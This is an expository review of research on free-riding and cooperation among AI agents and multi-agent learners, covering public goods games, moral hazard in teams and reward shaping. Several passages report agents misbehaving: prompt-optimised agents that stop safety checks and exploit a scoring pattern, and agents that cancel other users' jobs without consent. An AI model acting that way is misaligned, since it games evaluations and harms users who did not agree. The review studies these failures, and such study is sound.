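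Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* that contributions declined gradually in a game with a known end, where backward induction predicts no contributions. Three copies of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large played ten rounds, knew the number in advance, and contributed either 10 tokens or nothing in each round. Roughly 40–60% contributed at first, and cooperation had collapsed by the final rounds. Contributions were generally higher with a multiplier of 2.9 than with one of 1.1. They fell faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones, which no theory of repeated games would predict. Each average covers only six to ten games.

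Smaller models showed no such decline. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the standard example for ten rounds with Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. People's contributions in the comparison data fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' rose by 0.13 to 0.24. When the prompt pointed out the last round, the largest model kept contributing as before in all but one of the settings tested. It contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt gave a continuation probability than when it gave a fixed end, but the smaller Qwen models showed no such difference.

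Teo explains these results with level-k theory, which ranks players by how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. On this account, a model associates a type of game with a fixed depth of reasoning and doesn't revise its beliefs between rounds. But identical agents that match each other's contributions could also produce flat contributions. The largest model did tend to match others. When Teo gave it a figure for the others' average contribution, it contributed 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token in that average. Its failure to react to the previous round is therefore better evidence for Teo's account than the flat contributions are.

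Language models may gain the ability to reason backward from the end of a game as they scale. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which more capable models defected in the last round of a finite game.

### Longer histories

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model agents often cooperate less when they see more of the past, even though retaliation requires some memory of what others did. Two or three copies of the same model played four social dilemmas, each of which continued after every round with probability 0.99, up to a limit of 500 rounds. The prompt told the agents to aim for the highest long-term reward, and the researchers varied the number of past rounds it included from 0 to 80. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of seven open models and four games. In the other ten, it stayed at 95% or more whenever the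 agents had any history.

In the three-player public goods game, six of the seven models contributed at most about 11% of the time with no history. GPT-OSS-120B's contribution rate rose to 75% with two rounds of history but fell to 4% with 80 rounds. Llama-3.3-70B contributed almost every time with either length.

Liu and colleagues suggest that agents retaliate when a past defection is still in the history they see, which adds more defections to the record. An agent that sees only the last two rounds soon stops seeing the original defection, so it acts much as if it were following a forgiving strategy. In a trust game that paired agents with different memory lengths, a Llama-4-Scout agent with 80 rounds of history had a cooperation rate 28 percentage points lower than its partner with two.

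To check whether long prompts were confusing the agents, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all but the last two with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation in the trust game recovered substantially in all five models they tested. The content of the history therefore matters more than its length. A long record of defection is a good reason to expect more defection, so the agents' reaction to it was not necessarily a mistake.

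### Seeing what others contribute

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, found that giving agents information about individuals reduced contributions, although in theory it should help a group deter free-riding. Ten agents played 20 rounds of a public goods game with a multiplier of 5, so each token an agent contributed returned 0.5 to that agent. By default, an agent saw its own history and the total in the pool. The researchers then let some agents see the past contributions of particular others.

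The group's payoff was 9,299 when agents could not see individual contributions and 5,514 when they could see everyone's. These totals, which give slightly more weight to early rounds, imply that the agents contributed about 66% of their tokens in the first case and 29% in the second. Agents tended to move towards the contributions they could see, and in this game low contributions spread. In theory, individual records help only if agents can target a free-rider, but these agents could respond only by changing their own contributions, which affected the whole group.

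More information generally helped or made no difference in games where individual and group interests were aligned. In the public goods game, with the number of observation links held fixed, the group did worst when it was split into two tightly connected clusters with a narrow bridge between them. All these results come from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a model less prone to imitation might react differently.

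### Hundreds of agents

Asking a model for every move becomes expensive in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, instead asked each model to describe a strategy for the whole game and then turn it into code. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per game when told to serve the group, and another 512 when told to be selfish. The strategies played for 20 rounds in groups of 4 to 256, and the only feedback after each round was the number of members that had cooperated.

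The researchers then simulated 512 users, who tended to copy the model and the instruction of users with higher payoffs. In the public goods game with groups of 4, about 40% of users ended up with the collective instruction, and groups achieved 65% of the possible gain over the worst outcome. With groups of 64, these figures were 11% and 4%. Selfish instructions also dominated the larger groups in a collective-risk game and a common-pool game.

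In the public goods game, the return on each contributed token fell as the group grew. The multiplier stayed at 2, so a token returned 0.5 to its owner in a group of 4 and only 0.03 in a group of 64. Contributions also fell at a return of 0.03 in the human groups of 40 that Isaac and colleagues studied. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the collapse came from the number of agents and how much from the lower return.

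Copying successful agents doesn't always spread free-riding. In the collective-risk study, Huynh and colleagues simulated a similar process with groups of six. When one group was the whole population, copying favoured Qwen3-235B, because an agent that contributes less always earns more than the others in its own group. When 30 agents mixed at random between groups, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. In this larger population, low contributors also earned less when their small contributions caused their groups to fail.

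### Does better reasoning cause free-riding?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that stronger reasoning can lead models to individually rational strategies that harm the group. Their evidence comes from comparing models that also differ in their training data and in how their developers shaped their behaviour. But when they varied reasoning effort within one model, o3-mini, average contributions rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The last figure comes from the single run in which 30% of choices were free-riding, so more effort may have made the agents more extreme rather than more generous.

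Liu and colleagues provide better evidence for the claim, because they had the same models play with and without written reasoning. The models often sustained cooperation better without it. In the trust game with 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it answered directly, but cooperated only 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. But that is the largest gap they report, and the same model contributed every time in the public goods game when it reasoned.

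What a model reasons about also seems to affect whether it cooperates. The same researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences, all taken from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its contributions rose from 50% to almost 100%, and it also cooperated more in the three games it was not trained on. Since 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead, but either way its written reasoning no longer led it to defect.

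Models can also free-ride without extended reasoning. The Qwen3-235B agents that stopped contributing in the last round used a version of the model with no thinking mode. CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark, found that recent models defect in single-shot dilemmas with or without reasoning.

Some agents that appear to free-ride are following instructions. In the public goods game of Willis and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies cooperated 68% of the time under the collective instruction and 8% under the selfish one. GPT-5.4 Mini's rate fell from 67% to 9%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's fell less, from 39% to 14%. In the three-player game, the agents that Huynh and colleagues gave a selfish personality contributed at most about 2% of the time. These results show that models follow instructions, but reveal little about what they would do without them.

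The free-riding of o1-mini is closer to a disposition, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave it no goal in the prompt. But each agent's record included its total payoff and rank, which a model could take as a hint to compete. Obedience is a poor explanation for the decline in cooperation that Liu and colleagues observed, because they told agents to maximise long-term reward in a game that would very probably continue, and the agents would all have earned more by continuing to cooperate.

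The collective-risk study allows the most direct comparison because the same models played with and without a stated goal. At 90% risk, the Claude, Gemini and GPT models still contributed their fair share when told that only their own payoff mattered. But at that risk, unlike in a single round of the public goods game, contributing can be in an agent's own interest. If the other five agents each contribute exactly 20 units, an agent that contributes nothing keeps 4 units on average, compared with 20 if it contributes its share. The result therefore doesn't show that these models would resist free-riding in general.

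## Do AI agents hold back effort when they share a task?

In a public goods game, the computer records each contribution as a number of tokens. In shared work, agents contribute effort, such as testing a program or passing on a warning, and the other agents may see only the finished product. This makes free-riding easier to hide. It is also harder to identify because an agent may leave a job undone without gaining anything, perhaps because nobody gave it the job or it never read the message asking for help. Such an agent may need only a clearer instruction, rather than the reason to contribute that a free-rider needs.

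### Moral hazard in teams

Suppose four agents share their output equally, and each can check its part of the work. Each check takes effort worth 2 units and adds 6 units to the team's output. The team gains a net 4 units, but the agent that does the check receives only a quarter of the 6, or 1.5. It would lose 0.5 by checking, so it skips the check. If all four skip their checks, they gain nothing, although each would gain 4 if they all checked.

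Economists call it moral hazard when an agent takes too little care because care takes effort and the others can't see whether it was careful. Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that a team cannot solve this problem just by dividing its output differently. Under any rule that bases pay only on total output and pays out exactly that output, the level of effort that is best for the team is not an equilibrium.

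The four checks show why. Together they add 24, but only 18 if one agent skips its check. Nobody knows who skipped, so the rule can deter all four agents only by cutting each one's pay by at least 2 when output falls to 18. Those cuts total at least 8, but output has fallen by only 6, and a rule that pays out all the output can't cut total pay by more than output falls. A team of two wouldn't have this problem, because an equal split would give each agent 3 of the 6 that its check adds. But Holmström assumed that agents can vary their effort in small steps, in which case the problem affects any team of two or more. An efficient team adds effort until the last bit produces only as much as it costs. An agent that leaves out this last bit saves about as much as the team loses, and to deter this the rule would have to cut every member's pay by about that amount.

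Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives the full proof and a remedy, which is to stop paying out the whole output. Each agent receives a bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. With a bonus of 5, an agent that skips its check saves 2 but loses 5. The four bonuses total 20, so nobody in the team receives the remaining 4 of the 24.

This remedy has weaknesses. If one check is missing, the agents must give up the 18 they have already produced, but they would rather share it, so somebody outside the team has to hold the output. But if the outsider keeps whatever it doesn't pay out, it receives 18 when one agent skips and only 4 when nobody does, so it could profit by paying an agent slightly more than 3 to skip. The bonus also gives an agent no reason to check if it expects a colleague to skip, since it will lose the bonus either way.

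The bonus may also fail if agents dislike risk, according to Rasmusen's *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (1987). But risk aversion makes another solution possible, which Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract. If output is low, all the agents but one are punished. The team still pays out everything it produces, and the risk of being punished can be enough to deter shirking. Rasmusen found that this works only if agents are wealthy enough or averse enough to risk.

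Measuring more than one aspect of the output can also help, because shirking by different agents can then affect the measurements in different ways. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that four agents who each choose a single level of effort can almost always find an efficient rule that pays out everything, as long as the output has at least two measurable dimensions.

Holmström's theorem concerns a single round. If the same four agents keep working together and can see the exact output, they can agree to stop checking for good once output falls below 24. An agent that skipped would gain 0.5 at once and lose 4 in every later round, so the threat deters skipping if the continuation probability is at least 0.11. The threat is weaker when output also varies by chance, as in any repeated game with noisy observation.

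### Paying for a check that helps another agent

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns Holmström's problem into a text game, the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. In the two-agent version, each agent has a case with several options whose values it can see. One option is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. Each agent first chooses whether to answer an easy question and earn 0.35, or query the other agent's case and lose 0.10. An agent that queries can then post an anonymous warning on a public board. Both agents then pick an option. Each earns 0.15 for picking the best safe option in its own case, and another 0.50 if both do so.

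If both agents query and use the warnings, each earns 0.55. If neither does, and neither guesses the safe option, each earns 0.35. An agent that queries alone gets −0.10, while its partner gets 0.50. The game is therefore a Stag Hunt, and querying is risky because it is the better choice only if an agent is more than 90% confident that its partner will query too. When a query costs between 0.15 and 0.30, the game becomes a social dilemma, because an agent does better by not querying even if its partner is certain to query. Above 0.30, the agents do better if both answer the easy question than if both query.

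To isolate the private incentive, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that always did its part. A query was then certain to bring team success, and answering the easy question was certain to prevent it. Team success was worth 1.00 in total, and Malenfant varied the share of it that went to the tested agent. A query therefore pays for the agent when

private share > 0.35 + query cost

At a cost of 0.10, the agent needs a share of more than 45% to gain from making the query. With a smaller share, the query still benefits the team, but the agent gets back less than the query's cost.

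GPT-5.6 Sol, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Claude Opus 4.8 switched to querying close to the predicted boundary, with average errors of 0.013, 0.024 and 0.030 respectively. Sol always queried when doing so would have left it 0.05 better off, and never when it would have left it 0.05 worse off. Nemotron behaved almost identically. Both models understood the payoffs, so they were free-riding in the strict sense when they declined to query. However, the game had assigned them a private payoff, and they may simply have been pursuing it.

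Other models queried even when doing so lowered their own payoff. Fable 5 did so in 97.9% of such decisions, and Muse Spark 1.1 queried more than half the time at every share and cost. Opus 4.8 queried in 46.3% of such decisions overall but only 14.8% just below the boundary, so it must have queried more often when the loss was larger. All the models could identify the action with the higher payoff almost without error, so misunderstanding doesn't explain these choices. In their explanations, Fable and Opus sometimes acknowledged the loss but prioritized keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

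The full game, in which two copies of a model play each other, gave different results:

| Model | Queried | Earned the reward for the easy question | Team success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 10% | 78% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51% | 0% | 22% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 44% | 24% | 20% |
| Fable 5 | 27% | 71% | 0% |

Fable usually took the private reward in the full game, although it had nearly always queried alongside the scripted partner. With the scripted partner, a query guaranteed team success, but in the full game success also depends on what the partner does. Fable may therefore have doubted its partner rather than tried to exploit it, and a credible promise from the partner might help more than a larger share of the reward. Muse failed for a different reason. It broke the required format at some stage more than half the time and never earned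 the private reward, so it gained nothing by not querying. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, queried 78% of the time, but the information led to a correct choice in only 9% of cases.

Sol also cooperated at costs where free-riding on a reliable partner would have earned it more. When a query cost 0.20 or 0.25, Sol still queried about 80% of the time and Opus did so about 55% of the time.

Querying is riskier in larger groups because the team reward requires every agent to choose correctly. At the standard cost, querying in a group of ten is worthwhile only if an agent expects each of the others to query with a probability of almost 99%. Sol queried 96% of the time in groups of ten, and all ten agents chose correctly in 69% of episodes, roughly what a 4% error rate per agent would produce. Opus queried 90% of the time in pairs but only 15% of the time in groups of ten, and took the private reward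 the rest of the time. Greed and doubt about the other agents could explain this drop equally well.

### Team success without checking

Malenfant then tried to improve the agents' prompts with GEPA, a method in which a model reviews scored records of its own play and rewrites its instructions. Muse's team success rose from 22% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51% to 0.3%.

The agents had found that the unsafe option in the standard version of the game was always the one with the highest visible value. The prompts did not mention this, but the model could infer it from the scores of many episodes. All three of Muse's optimised prompts ended up with the same rule, which was to treat the top option as unsafe and choose the next one. An agent whose team follows this rule can also answer the easy question and earn 1.00, compared with 0.55 when both agents query.

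Skipping the check wasn't free-riding, because it made nobody else worse off while the pattern held. But it left the team unprotected when the pattern changed: with the same prompts, team success fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option no longer depended on value, and to zero when it was always the least valuable option. With Muse's original prompt, the success rates were 89% and 100%, respectively. A team's score can therefore rise as its agents stop checking, and the harm appears only when the environment changes.

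Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, trains prompts on sets of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options. It rewards a query only if, in every version of the case, querying gives a better result than the best alternative without a query. Muse and Opus then queried every time and always succeeded, whatever the pattern. But Opus kept querying even when the least valuable option was the unsafe one. A query never improved on the best alternative there, so the method restored checking without teaching Opus when to skip it.

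### Teams with a common goal

In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), the agents had no private payoff. The tasks came from earlier work on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, in which teams of agents produced more effective but less ethical solutions than single agents. In the first task, agents built a program that decides whether to treat hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals on the test data, so the agents had to choose between them.

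The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same model. The manager divided the program into eight parts, and the coders could not message each other. With Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

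In another task, agents building a program to recommend news articles had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Teams running Opus 4.1 also wrote less ethical consulting proposals than a single agent did, but most of the other models showed smaller gaps on that task. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave in a team on another.

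Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group fail to deal with a problem that each would have dealt with alone. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams running Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Controlling for these behaviours reduced the average gap across the five models from 24 points to 4. On this measure, diffusion of responsibility accounts for 84% of the gap. For the news recommender, the figure was 16% and not statistically significant. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so neither figure proves that the behaviours caused the gap.

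The changes that the researchers made to the teams did allow causal comparisons. The table shows how much each one raised the safety score compared with an unmodified team, averaged across the five models:

| Change | Sepsis (points) | News recommender (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 13 | 4 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26 | 2 |
| Written safety specification | 15 | 5 |
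| Safety lead and specification together | 32 | 9 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 | 12 |

The gains from the group chat in the sepsis task and from the safety lead in the news task could be due to chance. The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. The written specification barely changed how often agents tested the program, so it probably worked by making them more cautious in their own parts. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers asked the reviewers to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either.

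These lapses resemble free-riding, since each agent left a useful check to others. But the coders shared a goal and gained nothing by skipping the check. They also had good reason to stay within their assigned parts, because agents that exceed their instructions can cause harm too. If the effort of checking had been the obstacle, a safety lead would have had the same reason to avoid it. Yet appointing one worked in the sepsis task without any extra reward, which suggests that the agents were willing to check once the job was assigned to one of them. Training on a shared reward, by contrast, can produce lazy agents, which learn to do little because their team-mates earn the reward for them.

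### Agents that serve different users

Agents that work for different people may have a private reason to hold back. In Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, each user had a separate agent, and all of them shared a limited resource. The researchers compared these teams with a single coordinator that served every user. Even when the agents could message each other, the teams usually did worse:

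| Environment and measure | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget: value of completed jobs | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for adding code before a release: value of changes added | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic: urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 70% | 85% | 45% | 60% |

The first two rows are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic figures cover cases where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls.

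The computing budget gives agents an incentive to free-ride. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens (units of text that a model generates) from a budget of 100 million. All the jobs started automatically, so some agents had to pause or cancel theirs. An agent that left its own jobs running would benefit if the others stopped theirs.

Most of the evidence points to inaction rather than calculated self-interest. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at least once, but in teams of sixteen only 10% and 25% did. Inaction often didn't serve the agents' own users either, because larger teams spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished.

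Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead with no jobs of its own, which raised the group's score in every version they tried, even when the lead could only give advice. Teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator when the researchers told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value. Part of this advantage may come from the instruction, since they had told the coordinator only to do its best for everyone. The users had also told their agents to follow the lead's decisions, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would follow a lead without being told to.

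Some agents instead interfered with other users' jobs. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank them without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually had higher group scores, but the affected users had not agreed to the loss.

The failures in the other environments look more like problems of coordination or attention. In the code queue, teams did not put the most valuable changes first. Once all the agents knew the priority order, Opus 5 agents performed about as well as a team with a lead. Sonnet 5 agents also needed an instruction to drop the least important change.

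At the clinic, an agent had to move a routine appointment to make room for an urgent patient. Opus 5 agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead, while Sonnet 5 agents offered alternatives such as a place on a waiting list. When facts arrived over several calls, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 missed. Messages between agents did not solve this, and Opus 5 teams did better without them. It worked much better to tell agents explicitly to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. These instructions raised success across all the clinic scenarios from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5, both above the coordinator's rate.

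In the fourth environment, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. Coordinators met this request about twice as often as teams did. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but had the message in its working context in only 47–67% of cases. When the researchers reran failed episodes, letting only one lead agent place the order made no difference, although a lead had helped with the computing budget, where nobody was setting priorities. Here the problem was an unread message, and blocking the order until the lead had read its messages raised the share of reruns that met the request from 46% to 73% for Opus 5 and from 30% to 62% for Sonnet 5.

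### Agents that act alike

Copies of the same model often make the same choice in the same situation, which can quickly exhaust a shared resource. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that sent requests 30 times per second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The agents had the same incentive to overuse the system as users of any common-pool resource, but their similarity made the congestion worse because they all chose the same tactic at once.

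In the same work, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other. They settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Defecting lets an agent free-ride on a partner who cooperates, but here no partner was cooperating. Anthropic attributes both outcomes to conformity and suggests a central forum where agents can agree on common rules. A forum alone may not be enough, because the agents in the prisoner's dilemma could already communicate.

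Agents that act alike can waste a resource even when none of them has a reason to free-ride. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. When all nine received the same random number with their instructions, they tended to choose the same service and left capacity unused elsewhere. Giving each agent a different number reduced the loss without any reward or punishment. In two of the models, the agents chose each service about as often overall in both conditions, so the improvement in those models came from agents in the same group spreading out their choices.

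## Can changing the agents' rewards stop free-riding?

A safety lead or a clearer instruction can help agents that share a goal, but neither changes what an agent gains by withholding. Whoever trains the agents can change that gain directly, because they choose the training reward. Reward shaping means adding terms to this reward or dividing the group's rewards differently among the agents.

Changing the agents' rewards can make a large difference. In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues trained agents to play Clean Up. Agents rewarded only for their own apples had a return of 0, while agents also rewarded for each of the others' apples, at half the weight of their own, reached 1,780.

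### Why separate training leads to free-riding

In Clean Up, an agent earns a point as soon as it picks an apple, but cleaning the river brings a reward only later, if at all. Hughes and colleagues point out that learning to connect an action with its distant consequences is error-prone, so agents tend to first learn to pursue the quick reward.

Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that whenever one agent improves its policy, the experience the others learn from changes as well. In Clean Up, this can work against the cleaners, because as one agent gets better at cleaning, staying in the orchard earns the others more reward, and their training pushes them to do it more often.

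Better learning algorithms might solve both of these problems, but an agent's own reward also leaves out what the others gain or lose. In the standard example, a contributed token returns 0.4 to its owner and 1.2 to the other three agents together. The contributor's reward doesn't include the 1.2, so an agent that learns perfectly from its own reward will learn to keep its tokens.

### One reward for the whole team

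The simplest change is to train every agent on the group's total reward. A contributed token raises that total by 0.6, so contributing always increases an agent's reward. In the version of Commons Harvest without walls, Guo and colleagues' agents earned 420 with a common reward and 67 with individual rewards. In Clean Up, the common reward raised the return from 0 to 970.

When agents share a common reward, it is difficult to work out whose actions earned it, a problem called credit assignment. If one agent does something useful while another gets in the way, both receive the same reward. In 2017, Sunehag and colleagues described a failure that can result. Once one agent has learned a useful policy, a second agent's experiments tend to disrupt it and lower the team's reward, so the second agent learns to do very little.

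Researchers call this a lazy agent. Like a free-rider, it benefits from others' work, but it would earn more if it learned to help, whereas a free-rider gains by withholding effort. A lazy agent lacks information about its own effect on the team, and a larger share of the reward would not provide that information.

Difference rewards, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed around 2000, provide this information. Each agent's reward is the team's total minus what the total would have been if that agent had taken some default action:

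difference reward of i = G(what everyone did) − G(the same, with i's action replaced by the default)

If withholding is the default in the standard example, an agent's difference reward is always 12 for contributing and 0 for withholding. Contributing raises the total payoff from 116 to 128 when the other three agents contribute, and from 80 to 92 when none of them do. With a common reward, contributing also adds 12, but the other agents' choices can move the total by as much as 36, which makes the agent's own effect harder to detect.

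It is hard to calculate what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. The public goods game has a formula for this, but in Clean Up someone would have to replay the episode without the agent's cleaning. Foerster and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network to estimate how the team would have done.

Sunehag and colleagues proposed another method, value decomposition, which represents the team's expected reward as a sum of one part per agent. In *SocialJax*, it did better than individual rewards in Commons Harvest, but in Clean Up its agents cleaned about 14 water tiles, compared with 110 under a plain common reward. Guo and colleagues explain that a simple sum cannot represent complex interactions between agents. For example, the value of cleaning depends on whether another agent is there to harvest.

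### Lazy agents among language models

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found lazy behaviour in ReMA, a system in which two language-model agents solve maths problems together. One agent plans and monitors while the other calculates. They take turns, run on the same model and receive one reward for the final answer. After training, the calculating agent often returned blank output or repeated what the planner had written.

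The researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's access to that agent's latest step and recording how much the model's predictions for the next step changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During training, the calculating agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero. The pair solved 75.0% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark before training and 74.4% afterwards. A prompt that discouraged trivial answers raised this to 75.6%.

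Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training formula, which divides the update from each attempt by its number of turns. If two attempts reach the same correct answer, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/4 in the long one. Training then reinforces the short attempt more strongly, unless the long one's update was at least twice as large before the division. Attempts with a lazy agent had fewer turns early in training, so the formula favoured them when they succeeded. The division also makes training discourage short failures more strongly, so this explanation holds only if short attempts succeed often enough.

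Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it, so the researchers added a bonus for steps that influenced the next one. To measure a step's influence more reliably, they averaged it with the influence of steps from other attempts that expressed a similar idea. This method borrows from the Shapley value, which credits each member of a team with its average contribution across all the teams it could join. They also let the calculating agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewarded restarts that made a correct answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

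| Training method | Average on seven maths benchmarks, 7-billion-parameter model | The same, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Revised method | 58.4% | 62.5% |

Under the original method, the pair did worse than one agent working alone. In the revised version, the smaller model scored 52.3% on a set of olympiad problems. Restoring the division lowered that score to 47.9%, and removing the influence bonus lowered it to 45.3%, so both changes seem to matter. But the bonus measures only influence, and a misleading step also changes what comes next, so the training still needs the reward for correct answers to distinguish useful steps from misleading ones.

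The calculating agent was not free-riding in the strict sense, because the reward included no penalty for effort that it could avoid by leaving the work to the planner.

### Bonuses that leave the equilibria unchanged

A trainer might try to encourage cleaning with a small bonus whenever the river gets cleaner. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a type of bonus that can speed up learning without changing which policies are best. The designer assigns a number, the potential Φ, to every state of the world. An agent that moves from state s to state s′ then receives

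bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor on later rewards. Over a whole episode, the potential that an agent gains on entering a state cancels out against what it loses on leaving. If the final state has a potential of zero, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's actions cannot change that amount.

In Clean Up, Φ might be the share of the river that is clean. An agent would receive a bonus as the waste disappeared and lose it as the waste returned or the episode ended. This shifts every policy's total reward by the same amount, so a policy that was optimal without the bonus remains optimal. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the proof to several agents learning together and showed that the equilibria stay the same.

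Such a bonus can still affect which equilibrium the agents learn. It may help in a Stag Hunt, or in the mushroom world where agents failed to connect their meals with later rewards, because the good outcome in both is already in each agent's interest. In the standard example, an agent gets 12 more by withholding, whatever the others do, with or without the bonus, so the trainer has to change the game itself to stop free-riding.

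### How much an agent must care about the others

One way to change the game is to add the others' gains to an agent's reward with some weight w. In the standard example, each contributed token costs its owner 0.6 and gives the others a total of 1.2. Contributing is worthwhile if

w × 1.2 ≥ 0.6

so w must be at least 0.5. The agent doesn't have to care about the others as much as about itself.

The agents can also achieve this by exchanging real rewards. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, studied an arrangement in which each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Contributing a token then changes an agent's final reward by

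−0.6 × s + 0.4 × (1 − s) = 0.4 − s

The first term is the agent's own loss, reduced because it keeps only part of its reward. The second is what it receives from the other three. An agent gains by contributing if s is below 0.4, so every agent must give away more than 60% of its reward. At exactly 60%, the agents are indifferent. This is the same condition as before, since an agent that keeps 40% of its own reward and receives 20% of each other agent's values their gains half as much as its own.

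In general, each agent can keep at most a fraction r/N of its own reward, which equals the return on a token. In a group of 100 with r fixed at 1.6, each agent must therefore give away 98.4% of its reward. If the return per token stays at 0.4, giving away 60% is enough for a group of any size. Unlike retaliation, the exchange doesn't depend on uncertainty about when the game ends. It works in a single round, and Willis and colleagues show by backward induction that a game with a known end needs the same transfers.

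Smaller transfers may be enough for partial cooperation. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis and colleagues analyse a public goods game in which contributions up to a certain level have a higher multiplier, k₁, than those above it, k₂. With n agents, each contributes up to that level when s is between k₂/n and k₁/n, and contributes everything only when s is below k₂/n.

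*SocialJax* tests reward exchange in simulated worlds. Its ratio is the weight an agent puts on each other agent's reward relative to its own, so a ratio of 0 means individual reward and 1 means common reward:

| World | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Commons Harvest, no walls | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Commons Harvest, rooms with one entrance | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
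| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Gift Refinement, a token gains value when its owner gives it away. Guo and colleagues think the temptation to free-ride is especially strong in this game because any reduction in sharing sharply lowers the return. The open orchard also needs a common reward, since restraint is harder when no walls separate the apples.

Agents in Clean Up did best at a ratio of 0.5, which fits the idea that agents learn more easily when their own actions keep some extra weight in their reward. The best ratio is uncertain because results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 340 at 0.5 and 410 at 0.75. But even at 0.25, agents did better than with a common reward.

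Agents can sometimes keep more of their rewards if they choose whom to pay. Willis and colleagues describe three agents in a circle, each of which can either take 1 for itself or give 3 to the next agent. If everyone divides its transfers equally between the other two, each can keep only 60% of its reward. If each pays only the agent that can help it, each can keep 75%. Linear programming, a common optimisation method, finds the smallest transfers for any such game. In the standard example, agents still can't keep more than 60%, because every contribution benefits all the other agents equally.

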